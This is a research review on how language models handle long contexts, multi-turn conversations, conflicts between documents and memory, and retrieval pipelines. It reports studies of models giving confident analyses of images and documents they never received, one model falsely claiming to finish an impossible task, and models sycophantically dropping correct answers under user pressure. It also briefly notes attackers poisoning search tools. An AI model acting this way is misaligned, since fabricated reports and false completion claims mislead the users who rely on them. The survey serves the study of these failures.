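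Many long-context tests hide a fact, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text, the "haystack", and ask about it in much the same words, so a model can pass by finding the words that match. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes that shortcut. One needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks about Saxony, the state that contains Dresden, which adds another step.

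The researchers built the haystacks from snippets of ten books and removed anything that might suggest another answer. They ran 7,540 tests on each model at each length, one for each combination of 58 question-needle pairs, 26 positions and five haystacks. The base score in the table measures how well the model did with at most 1,000 tokens.

| Model | Base score | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
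| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 89.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 72.1% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6% | 63.9% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 61.7% | 29.8% |

The high base scores show that the models could make the connection in a short text. At 32,000 tokens, ten of the twelve models scored less than half their base score, although all twelve accepted far longer texts.

Modarressi and colleagues also separated the effect of length from that of position. They kept the needle within the last 2,000 tokens and added text only before it, so that its distance from the question stayed the same. On the two-step questions, accuracy still fell as the text grew, and the needle's position within those 2,000 tokens made little difference. They concluded that the main problem was the number of tokens competing for attention. This fits the fact that tokens share a fixed total of attention weight,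 but they did not examine the models' internal computations to confirm it.

The order of words within the needle mattered too. "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" was easier than "The Semper Opera House is next to where Yuki lives". Modarressi and colleagues suggest that this is because the vector for the landmark can include information about Yuki only when the name comes first.

GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its base score on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but only up to 1,000 tokens when the text included a sentence that contained the question's key word but was unrelated to the answer. Search results often contain such sentences.

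Reasoning before answering helped, but it did not prevent a large drop in accuracy on long texts. On the ten hardest pairs, OpenAI's o1 reasoning model scored 99.9% on short texts and 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. The model must find the needle before it has much to reason about, and the question contains only one clue for finding it.

### The same task over several turns

In a conversation, the model writes part of its own context. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user supplies the details of a task bit by bit. They split each of 600 tasks, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents, into short pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, a second language model plays the user. Its first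 message is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the other facts follow one message at a time. If the melting comes last, a model that answers too early will give three hours instead of the correct five.

Each of 15 models received every task in three forms, ten times each: the original instruction, the instruction reworded as a list of pieces in one message, and those pieces sent one per message. With the list, the models averaged 95.1% of their original scores, so the rewording had little effect. With one piece per message, they averaged 61% of their original scores, even though the scoring favoured these conversations by counting each as a success as soon as the model gave a right answer.

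Performance fell mostly because the models became less consistent. For each task, Laban and colleagues compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (the 10th percentile). When the task was spread over a conversation, the good runs were on average 16% worse, and the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Splitting the task into just two messages was enough to cause the problem in the two models they tested this way.

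Laban and colleagues found that, in conversations, models tended to answer before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those early answers. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, which resembles their tendency to overlook information in the middle of a long context.

### What remains in 2026

Some newer models lose less performance when instructions are spread over several turns, but they still lose some. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran five models on Laban and colleagues' benchmark, scoring them from 0 to 1. When the instructions were split across turns, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna fell by 0.137 and that of Grok 4.5 by 0.164. The older GPT-4o lost 0.193, so Luna's loss was about 30% smaller. But DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, which are also newer than GPT-4o, lost more than it did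 (0.211 and 0.224). The ranking on complete instructions did not predict the size of the loss, since Grok 4.5 scored highest on them but Luna lost the least. Scores fell most on calling software functions and querying databases, and least on summaries.

Models also struggle with questions that require several pieces of evidence when the details arrive in separate messages. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, converted 750 such questions into conversations. For example, a user might ask about a television series and add in a later message that its creator also voices a certain character. Ten models answered using seven search methods. On a score based on word overlap with the right answer, they did 11.7% worse on average than when they got the whole question at once. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in both conditions but still lost 5.4 points out of 100. Gemma-4-31B,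 an open-weight Google model, lost only 0.7 points, so a large loss is not inevitable, although its answers varied more from run to run.

The weakness that NOLIMA exposed persists in some small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports these scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Test | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A question-answering test, QA-1 | 86.4% | 77.0% |
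| NOLIMA | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| NOLIMA, with the paper's method | 56.5% | 29.1% |

The method adjusts how the model encodes position, depending on the question. It raises the scores considerably, but the model still loses about half its score between the two lengths, as it did without the method. This supports Modarressi and colleagues' view that position is only part of the problem. A model this small is a poor guide to how leading models perform, but many people run small models on their own hardware.

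Errors can also carry forward through a long conversation, because a model often works from its own earlier statements instead of returning to the source. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that tells a customer "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The assistant had decided this four turns earlier, by combining the customer's health reason for cancelling with a record it had looked up long before. If that decision was wrong, the final statement would repeat the mistake, and the nearest tool result would not expose it, because that result confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance.

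Tang and colleagues tested methods that estimate which earlier text influenced a given sentence. The methods found 11–38% of the original sources when applied once to the final answer, and 82–94% when applied again to each intermediate turn, working backwards. The exact figures are uncertain because language models produced the reference answers and people checked only samples and disputed cases. Still, the large difference suggests that much of the information reaches the answer through intermediate turns.

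### Not found, not combined, or overridden

Suppose the context holds fifty leaflets. One gives the date a lighthouse opened, another gives the date of a storm, and a user asks how many years passed between the opening and the storm. A model can fail because its attention misses one of these two leaflets, or because it picks out both but fails to combine the dates. It can also pick out both but use a date from a leaflet about another lighthouse, or a wrong date from one of its own earlier replies. All of these failures can produce the same wrong number, so researchers have to distinguish them by changing the context and checking whether the answer improves.

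Researchers can test whether a model failed to find a passage by making the passage easier to find without removing the need to reason. Modarressi and colleagues did this by listing four names, including the correct one, with each question. The names gave the model words to look for, but it still had to connect Saxony with the opera house. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the two-step questions rose from 25.9% to 87.2%. Guessing among four names would give only 25%, so most of the model's failures came from not finding the passage.

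*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NOLIMA's texts to a million characters and requires the model to cite the needle as well as answer. When the answer is wrong, the citation indicates whether the model failed to find the evidence or found it but failed to use it. The paper identifies finding the evidence as the main difficulty.

A failure to combine evidence is harder to establish, because the researcher has to show that the model had every piece available at once. Handa and Azad found that one search with the complete question retrieved 56.7% of the supporting passages, while searches using only the user's latest message retrieved 61.0% over a whole conversation. The answers in the conversations were nevertheless worse, which Handa and Azad attribute to the models' failure to combine evidence across turns.

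But in their set-up, the model receives the conversation and the current turn's passages, not those from earlier turns. The last search alone found only 43.2%, so some of the evidence was no longer in the context when the model had to answer, unless its own replies had repeated it.

In a second, better comparison, Handa and Azad selected cases in which both the single question and the conversation had retrieved all the supporting passages, using searches that included all of the user's messages. The conversations still scored 11.6 points lower than the single questions. With this kind of search, the last turn alone found nearly as much as all the turns together (51.3% against 55.8%), so missing passages probably explain less of the gap. However, the conversations also contained the model's earlier answers, which may have misled it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect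 Retrieval* (2025) likewise concludes that finding the right text is not always enough.

Researchers can test for overriding by removing the competing text and leaving the evidence in place. Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. On tasks where the result is either right or wrong, this corrected 303 of 595 failures (51%) but turned 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) into failures. Results improved for function calls and worsened for programming, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping.

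Deleting every reply raised the average score across all tasks by only 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss from splitting tasks up. Misleading replies caused many individual failures, but this is a poor remedy because it also removes useful replies. Some answers would have changed on a second attempt even without the edit. To check this, Li and colleagues reran, without edits, 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, most of which had gone poorly. The edited versions still did much better than the reruns.

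Laban and colleagues found similar evidence when they had the simulated user repeat every detail in one message at the end of each conversation. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when it received the same list without the preceding conversation. The last message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier text caused the remaining 14-point gap. A model's parametric knowledge can also override a passage, and deleting text from the context doesn't remove that knowledge.

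Attention weights are difficult to interpret as evidence that a model has missed a passage. Jalilifard and colleagues compared the weights behind hallucinated and correct answers in four open models. Hallucinated answers were associated with attention spread more thinly over earlier tokens in Llama and Mistral models, and with tokens attending more to themselves in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B. These are correlations, and the questions came without documents, so they do not show that either pattern makes a model miss a passage. In Qwen3-14B, Li and colleagues found that the amount of attention on an earlier reply did not distinguish replies whose removal improved the result from those whose removal changed nothing.

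## What models do when the context is wrong, missing or contradicts their memory

When a document and a model's parametric knowledge disagree, either one can be wrong. To study these knowledge conflicts, researchers take a question that a model answers correctly from a document, change the answer in the document, and ask again. If the model's answer changes too, it came from the document; otherwise it came from memory.

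### Germany becomes Taiwan

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated this experiment in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. One of their questions was who the US fought in the First World War, and the passage described the American declaration of war on Germany in 1917. Their program replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage, but the model still answered "Germany".

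They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before the change, and calculated a memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is how often the model gives the original answer and p_s is how often it gives the substitute. The ratio excludes other answers.

The models were versions of Google's T5 that the researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions from passages. A model trained on questions about news articles kept the original answer up to 75% of the time. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, this rate rose with model size, from below 15% for a model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. It was also higher in models whose training passages had often been irrelevant, presumably because they had learned to rely less on the passage.

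Adding altered passages to the training data nearly removed the problem. On the training questions, the ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered passages also rose by 4 to 7 points for questions unlike those in training.

### A more convincing false document

Swapping a name in a passage leaves clues to the original. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) altered one passage so that it described London as the capital of the USA but still placed the Washington Monument there. Given this passage, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C."

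Xie and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting a different answer, for example that Jeff Dean, not Demis Hassabis, was chief scientist of Google DeepMind. They kept a question only if a separate model confirmed that the passage supported the different answer. They also dropped questions where a model changed its answer after reading a passage that agreed with its original one. The table gives the memorization ratio for different mixtures of passages.

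| Passages in the context | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two against the model's memory | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| One for, two against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| One for, one against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| Two for, one against | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |

When every passage contradicted their memory, the models nearly always followed the passages. Xie and colleagues conclude that models are very receptive to coherent evidence but have a strong confirmation bias when the evidence is mixed. That bias is clearer in GPT-4 than in ChatGPT, which followed its memory less than half the time when one passage supported it and one contradicted it. GPT-4 favored its memory most on popular subjects, where it followed it up to 80% of the time. The order of the passages also had a large effect on some models. Llama 2 7B followed its memory 33% of the time when the passage that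 agreed with it came first and 83% of the time when that passage came second.

If the altered document in a test is always wrong, a model could pass by ignoring documents altogether. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) therefore also included cases where the document was right and the model's memory was wrong. Its 1,294 questions covered drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places.

| Model | Followed the document when only it was right | Followed the document when only memory was right |
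|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 63% |
| Llama 3 | 79% | 53% |

The models differ much more in the last column than in the one before it. Most used a correct document well, but GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for a false one about twice as often as Claude Opus did.

Models were less likely to accept a false document when its answer was far-fetched. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the year in which Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a congressional committee. The correct answer was 1976, but GPT-4o answered 1975 from memory. It accepted a document that gave 1965, but went back to 1975 when the document gave 1899. If this pattern holds, models are most likely to copy small errors, such as the lighthouse leaflet's misprint of 1847 as 1874. Models also followed the document less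 often when they were more confident in their own answer. The rate fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points for every ten-point rise in that answer's probability, depending on the subject.

### Conflicts in newer models

Small models, at least, still respond differently to clumsy and convincing falsehoods. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, gave three open models the same false fact both as a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", and as a short passage, in which Messi is a professional drafted into the NBA. They tested each model before and after instruction tuning and recorded how often it followed the falsehood.

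| Model | One sentence: base → tuned | Passage: base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much more sceptical of a bare assertion, but a few invented details were enough to overcome most of that scepticism.

Leading models also respond to signs of credibility. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 on multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly on their own. The researchers added a claim that a particular wrong option was right, and varied its source. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a lookup tool,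 than when it was the user's own opinion. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record.

To check whether the models were only trying to please the user, the researchers told them that an independent grader, and not the user, would see the answer. This made little difference. The models seem to treat the claim as evidence, which is generally sensible. But the evidence in these prompts was only a label, and anyone who can write a false claim can also attribute it to an expert.

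Newer models can still rely too much on memory. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes an experiment in which Xu and colleagues changed the rules of the puzzle game Baba Is You to contradict familiar physics. Language models kept acting on the familiar rules.

### Reliance on context rises, then falls

Goyal, Baek and colleagues, in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested models at many points during instruction tuning on cases where the context contradicted their memory. Reliance on the context rose at first, then began to fall quite early in training, while scores on standard benchmarks kept rising. The initial rise was expected, because many of the requests used in instruction tuning come with a text to work from. They call this pattern context-parametric inversion and found it in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models and with several common tuning datasets.

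The models' reliance on context still fell after the researchers removed all overlap between the test and training data, so memorisation of the test facts alone does not explain the fall. Reliance also fell when they trained only on the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that include a context, which rules out a shortage of such examples as the cause.

They attribute this to training examples that include a context the model doesn't need. Suppose one example includes the Skerrow Point leaflet and asks who designed the lighthouse, which the model can't answer without reading the leaflet. Another includes a passage about France and asks for the capital, which the model could answer from memory. At the start of tuning, the model does badly on examples like the leaflet, so training pushes its attention towards the context. Once it handles those well, most of the remaining improvement comes from examples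 like the passage about France. The model can make the right answer to these even more probable by drawing on its memory, so its attention shifts away from the context. This shift then extends to facts that were not in the training data.

*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) supports part of this account, finding that instructions that really depend on the context were rare in three tuning datasets. Its remedy was to mark those examples with a special token during training. Adding that token to a prompt later made the model focus more on the user's text.

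Other remedies have only partly worked. Goyal and colleagues found that training on altered documents, as Longpre and colleagues had done, increased reliance on context only for tasks similar to those with altered documents. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues report that models trained on examples with supporting text ground their answers better but store and use less knowledge of their own. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3 models with relevant documents improved their answers when later documents were correct, but made them worse without documents and easier to mislead with false ones.

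### Deference in base models

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (October 2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues reported an apparently opposite starting point. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, from base model to final release. Each multiple-choice question appeared once on its own and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already shifted towards the suggested option. The base models also ranked sources in nearly the same order as their tuned versions, with a professor above a stranger who is usually wrong.

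Yao and colleagues separate two quantities that most tests combine. The lead is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested answer, measured before any suggestion. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a base model gives its own answer 4 times the probability of B, and the sentence makes B 10 times as probable relative to that answer. B is then 2.5 times as probable as the model's own answer, so the model switches to B. If tuning raises the initial preference to 50 to 1, the same sentence still leaves the model's own answer 5 times as probable as B. The tuned model looks less influenced by the sentence, although the sentence shifted the odds by the same factor. The researchers found a similar pattern. Later training multiplied the initial preference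 by between 2 and 20, while the sentence's effect stayed about the same in the Llama family and grew in the others.

Both findings can be true. Base models follow claims in the prompt, and tuning can still reduce how often answers follow the context because it makes the model more confident in its own answers. The results of Pandere and colleagues also fit this explanation, since a single sentence may no longer be enough to change a tuned model's answer, while a detailed passage still is. Yao and colleagues tested only versions from the ends of training stages, so they could not have seen a rise and fall within one stage.

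The explanations are harder to reconcile than the observations. Goyal and colleagues propose that tuning moves attention away from the context. If so, a claim in the context should push the model less after tuning, but Yao and colleagues mostly did not find this. However, they used one-sentence claims rather than documents. Measuring push and lead with documents throughout tuning would show which explanation accounts for more of the fall.

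Studies of model internals suggest that tuning adjusts a mechanism the base model already has. Pandere and colleagues identified attention heads that favour the context and others that favour memory, and found largely the same ones before and after tuning. Suppressing five context heads in the base models cut how often they followed the false sentence by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing random heads in the same layers changed little. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder et al., 2025) found a single internal setting that shifts a model between relying on context and relying on memory, and it worked in both base and instruction-tuned models of the same family.

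### Turning up the document

A developer who wants the model to follow the document rather than its memory can also change how the model chooses its words. In *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023), a LLaMA model is given a text saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina has won, it still answers "Two", which was right when its training data was collected.

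Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice for each token, once with the document and once without it. It then favours tokens that the document made more probable:

adjusted probability ∝ p_with × (p_with / p_without)^α

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The strength α is set by the developer, and 0 gives ordinary decoding. In terms of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, the same rule is:

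softmax[(1 + α) × logit_with − α × logit_without]

Suppose there are two possible answers. The new one, from the document, has a probability of 0.45 with the document and 0.05 without it. The old one, from memory, has 0.55 and 0.95. Ordinary decoding would choose the old answer. At a strength of 1, the calculation is:

- new answer: 0.45 × (0.45 / 0.05) = 4.05
- old answer: 0.55 × (0.55 / 0.95) ≈ 0.32

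The new answer's adjusted probability is 4.05 / (4.05 + 0.32), or about 0.93.

On documents altered with Longpre and colleagues' method, this raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion weights, started higher and gained less, going from 73.0% to 77.1%. Its score on the unaltered documents fell from 85.5% to 82.5%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to FLAN-T5 having already trained on those questions.

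A high score on the altered documents means repeating falsehoods, since the answer counted as right is the substituted name. Shi and colleagues intend the method for reliable documents, and the formula does not test whether a document is true. Suppose the old answer is 1847, the true date of the lighthouse, and the new one is 1874, the leaflet's misprint. With the same numbers as before, the model would slightly favor 1847 without the method but give 1874 a 93% probability with it.

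The more confident the model was in its remembered answer, the more strongly the formula favours a contradicting answer that reaches the same probability with the document. If the model had given 1874 a probability of 0.01 from memory, and the false leaflet had raised it to the same 0.45, the adjusted probability would be above 0.98. In the original example, the leaflet has to raise the new answer's probability only from 0.05 to about 0.19 for the method to prefer it. Researchers were still revising the technique in 2026, in papers such as *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* and *Two Views, Two Strengths*.

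Wu and colleagues tried a rule that instead makes the model rely less on the document. The model answers with and without the document, and the software keeps the answer the model was more confident in, after adjusting for the general rise in confidence that documents cause. GPT-4o's accuracy on conflicts between the document and its memory rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following a false document fell from 30.4% to 10.7% of cases, but errors from ignoring a correct one rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The test gives equal weight to false and correct documents, so the rule could easily add more errors than it removes when most documents are correct.

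### A false claim earlier in the conversation

Users can also put false statements into the context, where they stay as the conversation continues. Yao and colleagues had a user reply to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Base models mostly kept their answer, but every tuned version gave it up more often than its base model. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the tuned models switched to B on 61–100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Base models defer to claims in a prompt, but giving way to an objection seems to come mainly from later training.

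Retracting a false claim often doesn't undo its effect on the model. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested seven open models on two sets of questions, with a simulated user who argued for a wrong answer with growing insistence and then tried to repair the conversation. A repair counted as successful only if the model's answers and confidence returned almost to what they had been without the pressure.

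| Repair | Combinations restored |
|---|---|
| The user withdraws the claim, a system message tells the model to disregard it, or the model checks its own answer | 2–3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| A reconstruction of the facts of the task replaces the conversation | 12 of 14 |
| The software deletes the conversation | 14 of 14 |

The last result is almost guaranteed, since a model can't respond to a claim that appears nowhere in its context. Trusted evidence for the right answer also raised average accuracy, from 36.8% to 92.9%, even with the false claim still present. Shnaidman took that evidence from the test's own answers, so a real search would probably help less.

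Some models that accept a false answer recover without any repair. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, stopped each conversation as soon as a model accepted a false answer and then asked the question again. Llama 3.2 3B accepted the false answer on 300 of 313 questions. When asked again, it answered only 24 of those 300 correctly in the same conversation, but 267 in a new one. A small DeepSeek model gave in almost as often, on 62 of 67 questions, but answered all 62 correctly when asked again in the same conversation, so it seems to have agreed with the user for only one turn.

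The follow-up questions were worded differently in the old and new conversations, which could explain part of Llama's gap. But in a check on 46 cases with identical wording, Llama got 16 right with the full conversation and 42 right when the context held only the original question and a neutral reply. The researchers also tested six hosted models, including GPT-OSS 120B and Gemma 4 31B. Of 87 questions on which these models had accepted a false answer, they later got 79 right in the same conversation and 75 in a new one. Starting a new conversation therefore helps some models and makes no difference for others.

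### Files and images that never arrived

Sometimes the context lacks what the user is asking about. An upload can fail, a scanned PDF can have no readable text, or a link can lead to a login page. The software often gives the model no indication of this. The model then has a request to summarise a report, perhaps a filename, and a great deal of parametric knowledge about what such reports contain.

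OpenAI asked models about images that it had deleted from the prompt. Its o3 model gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay written by Anthropic's Claude, reports these figures. The drop suggests that training can largely teach a model to detect that an image is missing. The essay argues that progress has been uneven, because in an outside test GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts. But that test measured a different kind of failure, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is any worse with missing images.

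Invented summaries are especially hard to catch because the user probably wanted to avoid reading the document. The essay recommends that the software report which files and pages it passed to the model, and that answers quote the source. Either measure would reveal an empty upload without relying on the model to detect it.

Context can also be entirely irrelevant. Xie and colleagues gave models one unrelated passage along with questions the models had previously answered from memory. ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 72% of the time and its earlier answer only 10% of the time, so the passage usually stopped it from answering from memory. Llama 2 7B based its answer on the unrelated passage 92% of the time.

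### Whether a model should obey a document it has reason to doubt

The case for having a model always follow its documents is that people usually supply them because the model's memory is inadequate. On Wu and colleagues' news questions, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time from memory and 97% of the time with a correct article. A model that sometimes favours its memory will reject some of the updates the documents were meant to provide. Its errors will also be harder to trace. If the model always follows the leaflet, the tourist office can trace a wrong date to the misprint and correct it, but if the model sometimes substitutes its own date, the error could have come from the leaflet or from the model's memory.

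The case against always following the context is that some documents are wrong, a few of them deliberately. Wu and colleagues mention the Google search summaries that advised people to put glue on pizza, presumably after retrieving a joke or a mistaken page. Xie and colleagues raise the possibility that an attacker could control a search tool and use it to give the model disinformation. A wrong maximum dose in a drug leaflet could injure someone, and a model that has the right figure in its weights ought to use it.

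Whether a model should defer to a document depends largely on how often the document is right when it disagrees with the model's memory. Wu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. Suppose exactly one of the two is right in each case, and the document is right in a share r of cases. A model that always copied the document would be right r of the time. GPT-4o, using its own judgement, would be right 0.903r + 0.327(1 − r) of the time, so copying does better if r is above about 77%. For Claude Opus, which judged false documents better, the threshold is about 86%. A company's checked manuals may well be reliable enough to exceed that threshold, while pages from an open web search may not. This estimate weights all errors equally, but one wrong dose can matter more than many wrong dates.

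The results of Shapira and colleagues suggest that current models have difficulty accepting good corrections while rejecting bad ones. In one comparison, they gave models suggestions from a source described as trustworthy. Half of the suggestions were false, and half corrected a mistake the model had made. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 98% of the suggestions overall, so it must have accepted at least 96% of the false ones. Claude Opus 5 accepted 27%, so it must have rejected at least 46% of the corrections. Instructions that made a model less deferential to users also made it less responsive to credible sources.

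Developers can use the prompt to change how often a model follows a document over its memory. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 to follow the document strictly, it did so more often than when they told it to use reasonable judgement. It would often be more useful to report the disagreement. If a leaflet gives a date as 1874 but the model would otherwise answer 1847, the model could mention both dates and suggest checking. Tests that ask for a single date, or for one letter out of four, cannot reward that reply.

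## How retrieval grounding works, and where it breaks

Developers give models documents because they expect fewer errors that way. The expectation rests on four premises:

1. The fact that a user needs may be missing from the model's weights.
2. A search can find a passage that contains it.
3. A model can read a fact in a passage more reliably than it can recall one.
4. People can inspect and update a collection of documents, which is very hard to do with weights.

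Kalai and colleagues' analysis supports the first premise, since no training method can teach a model a birthday that its training text never gives. Whether the other premises hold depends on how well each step of the process works.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose the tourist office puts all its leaflets and guidebooks into a retrieval system, and a visitor asks who designed the lighthouse at Skerrow Point.

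Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into short passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), who introduced the method as retrieval-augmented generation in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. A split in the wrong place can lose information. If one passage ends with the name of the lighthouse and the next begins "Agnes Holm designed it", the second passage doesn't identify what she designed.

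An encoder, a small neural network, turns each passage into a vector. When a question arrives, another encoder does the same for it, and the software finds the passages whose vectors have the highest dot product (the sum of the two vectors' entries multiplied pair by pair) with the question's vector. Training gives similar vectors to a question and the passages that answer it, so "Who was the architect?" can match a passage that uses the word "designed" but not "architect".

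An older method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question. On questions people had typed into Google, Lewis and colleagues' system got 44.0% right with vectors and 31.8% with BM25. On a fact-checking task, BM25 did slightly better (75.1% against 74.5%), perhaps because the claims were full of names, which are easy to match exactly.

The encoder processes each passage without the question, so it can't pick out the details a particular question needs. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) explain in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* that a model which processes the question and a passage together ranks passages better but is far too slow to run on millions of passages. A common compromise is to run a fast vector search first, then re-rank only the passages it returns.

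Finally, the software puts the highest-ranked passages into the context with the question, and the model writes its answer. The passages are now ordinary context, so the model can miss one among many or rely on what it learned in training instead.

### The formula

Lewis and colleagues combine the search and the answer in a single probability:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p_η(z|x) × p_θ(y|x, z), summed over the k highest-ranked passages z

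Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, and z is a passage. The retrieval probability p_η(z|x) is proportional to exp(d(z) · q(x)), where d(z) is the passage's vector and q(x) is the question's. The second factor, p_θ(y|x, z), is the probability that the language model produces y from the question and passage z. Training used 5 or 10 passages per question.

With invented numbers for three passages, the calculation looks like this:

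| Passage | Retrieval probability | "Agnes Holm" after reading it | "Peter Vance" after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening of the lighthouse | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| The storm of 1902 and the repairs | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Walks near Skerrow Point | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Holm's total is 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.61 and Vance's is 0.25, so the system answers correctly. If the search had swapped the first two retrieval probabilities, Holm's total would fall to 0.40 and Vance's would rise to about 0.45. The system would then answer incorrectly because of the ranking alone, even though the right passage was among the three.

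This version bases the whole answer on one passage at a time. A variant lets each token y_i draw on a different passage, by summing over passages before each token and then multiplying:

p(y|x) ≈ Π_i Σ p_η(z|x) × p_θ(y_i|x, z, y_1 … y_{i−1})

Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the language model together to make right answers more probable, which raised the retrieval probability of passages that helped. This training didn't require anyone to label the right passages. Most current systems put all the passages into one context instead of summing answer probabilities over them, and the model's attention determines how much each passage contributes.

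### Searching more than once

Current models also use search as a tool. The model writes a query, the software runs it and adds the results to the context, and the model then either answers or writes another query. This helps when no single page has the answer. One test question asks which of the films written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. The model has to find out who created the series, look up his films, and compare their dates. (The answer is *Grave of the Vampire*.)

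The question comes from Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of tests from Google. They gave 15 models the same search tool and 1,884 questions. The models averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question, but more searching did not mean better answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 83.8%, averaging 3.4 searches, while Grok 4 Fast searched most and scored 67.3%. Repeated search can help a model recover from a poor query, but it can also compound an error, because a model that picks the wrong person in the first step will then look up the wrong films.

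### Supplying what memory lacks

A small model with a search system can beat a much larger one that answers from memory. On the Google questions, Lewis and colleagues' system scored 44.5% with a language model of 400 million weights, while a version of T5 with 11 billion weights, answering from memory, scored 34.5%.

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes 254 questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. GPT-5 answered 37.8% of them correctly without search and 63.8% with it. GPT-5-mini rose from 16.9% to 60.2%, almost closing the gap with GPT-5. Part of the gain may be spurious, because the researchers tested these models after publishing the questions, so a search could have found the answers.

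Lewis and colleagues replaced a system's copy of Wikipedia to test whether new documents would update its answers. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one.

| | Wikipedia of 2016 | Wikipedia of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Office-holders of 2016 | 70% | 12% |
| Office-holders of 2018 | 4% | 68% |

The weights stayed the same, so the change in the answers must have come from the documents. This is good evidence for the premise about updating, at least for short facts that an encyclopedia states directly.

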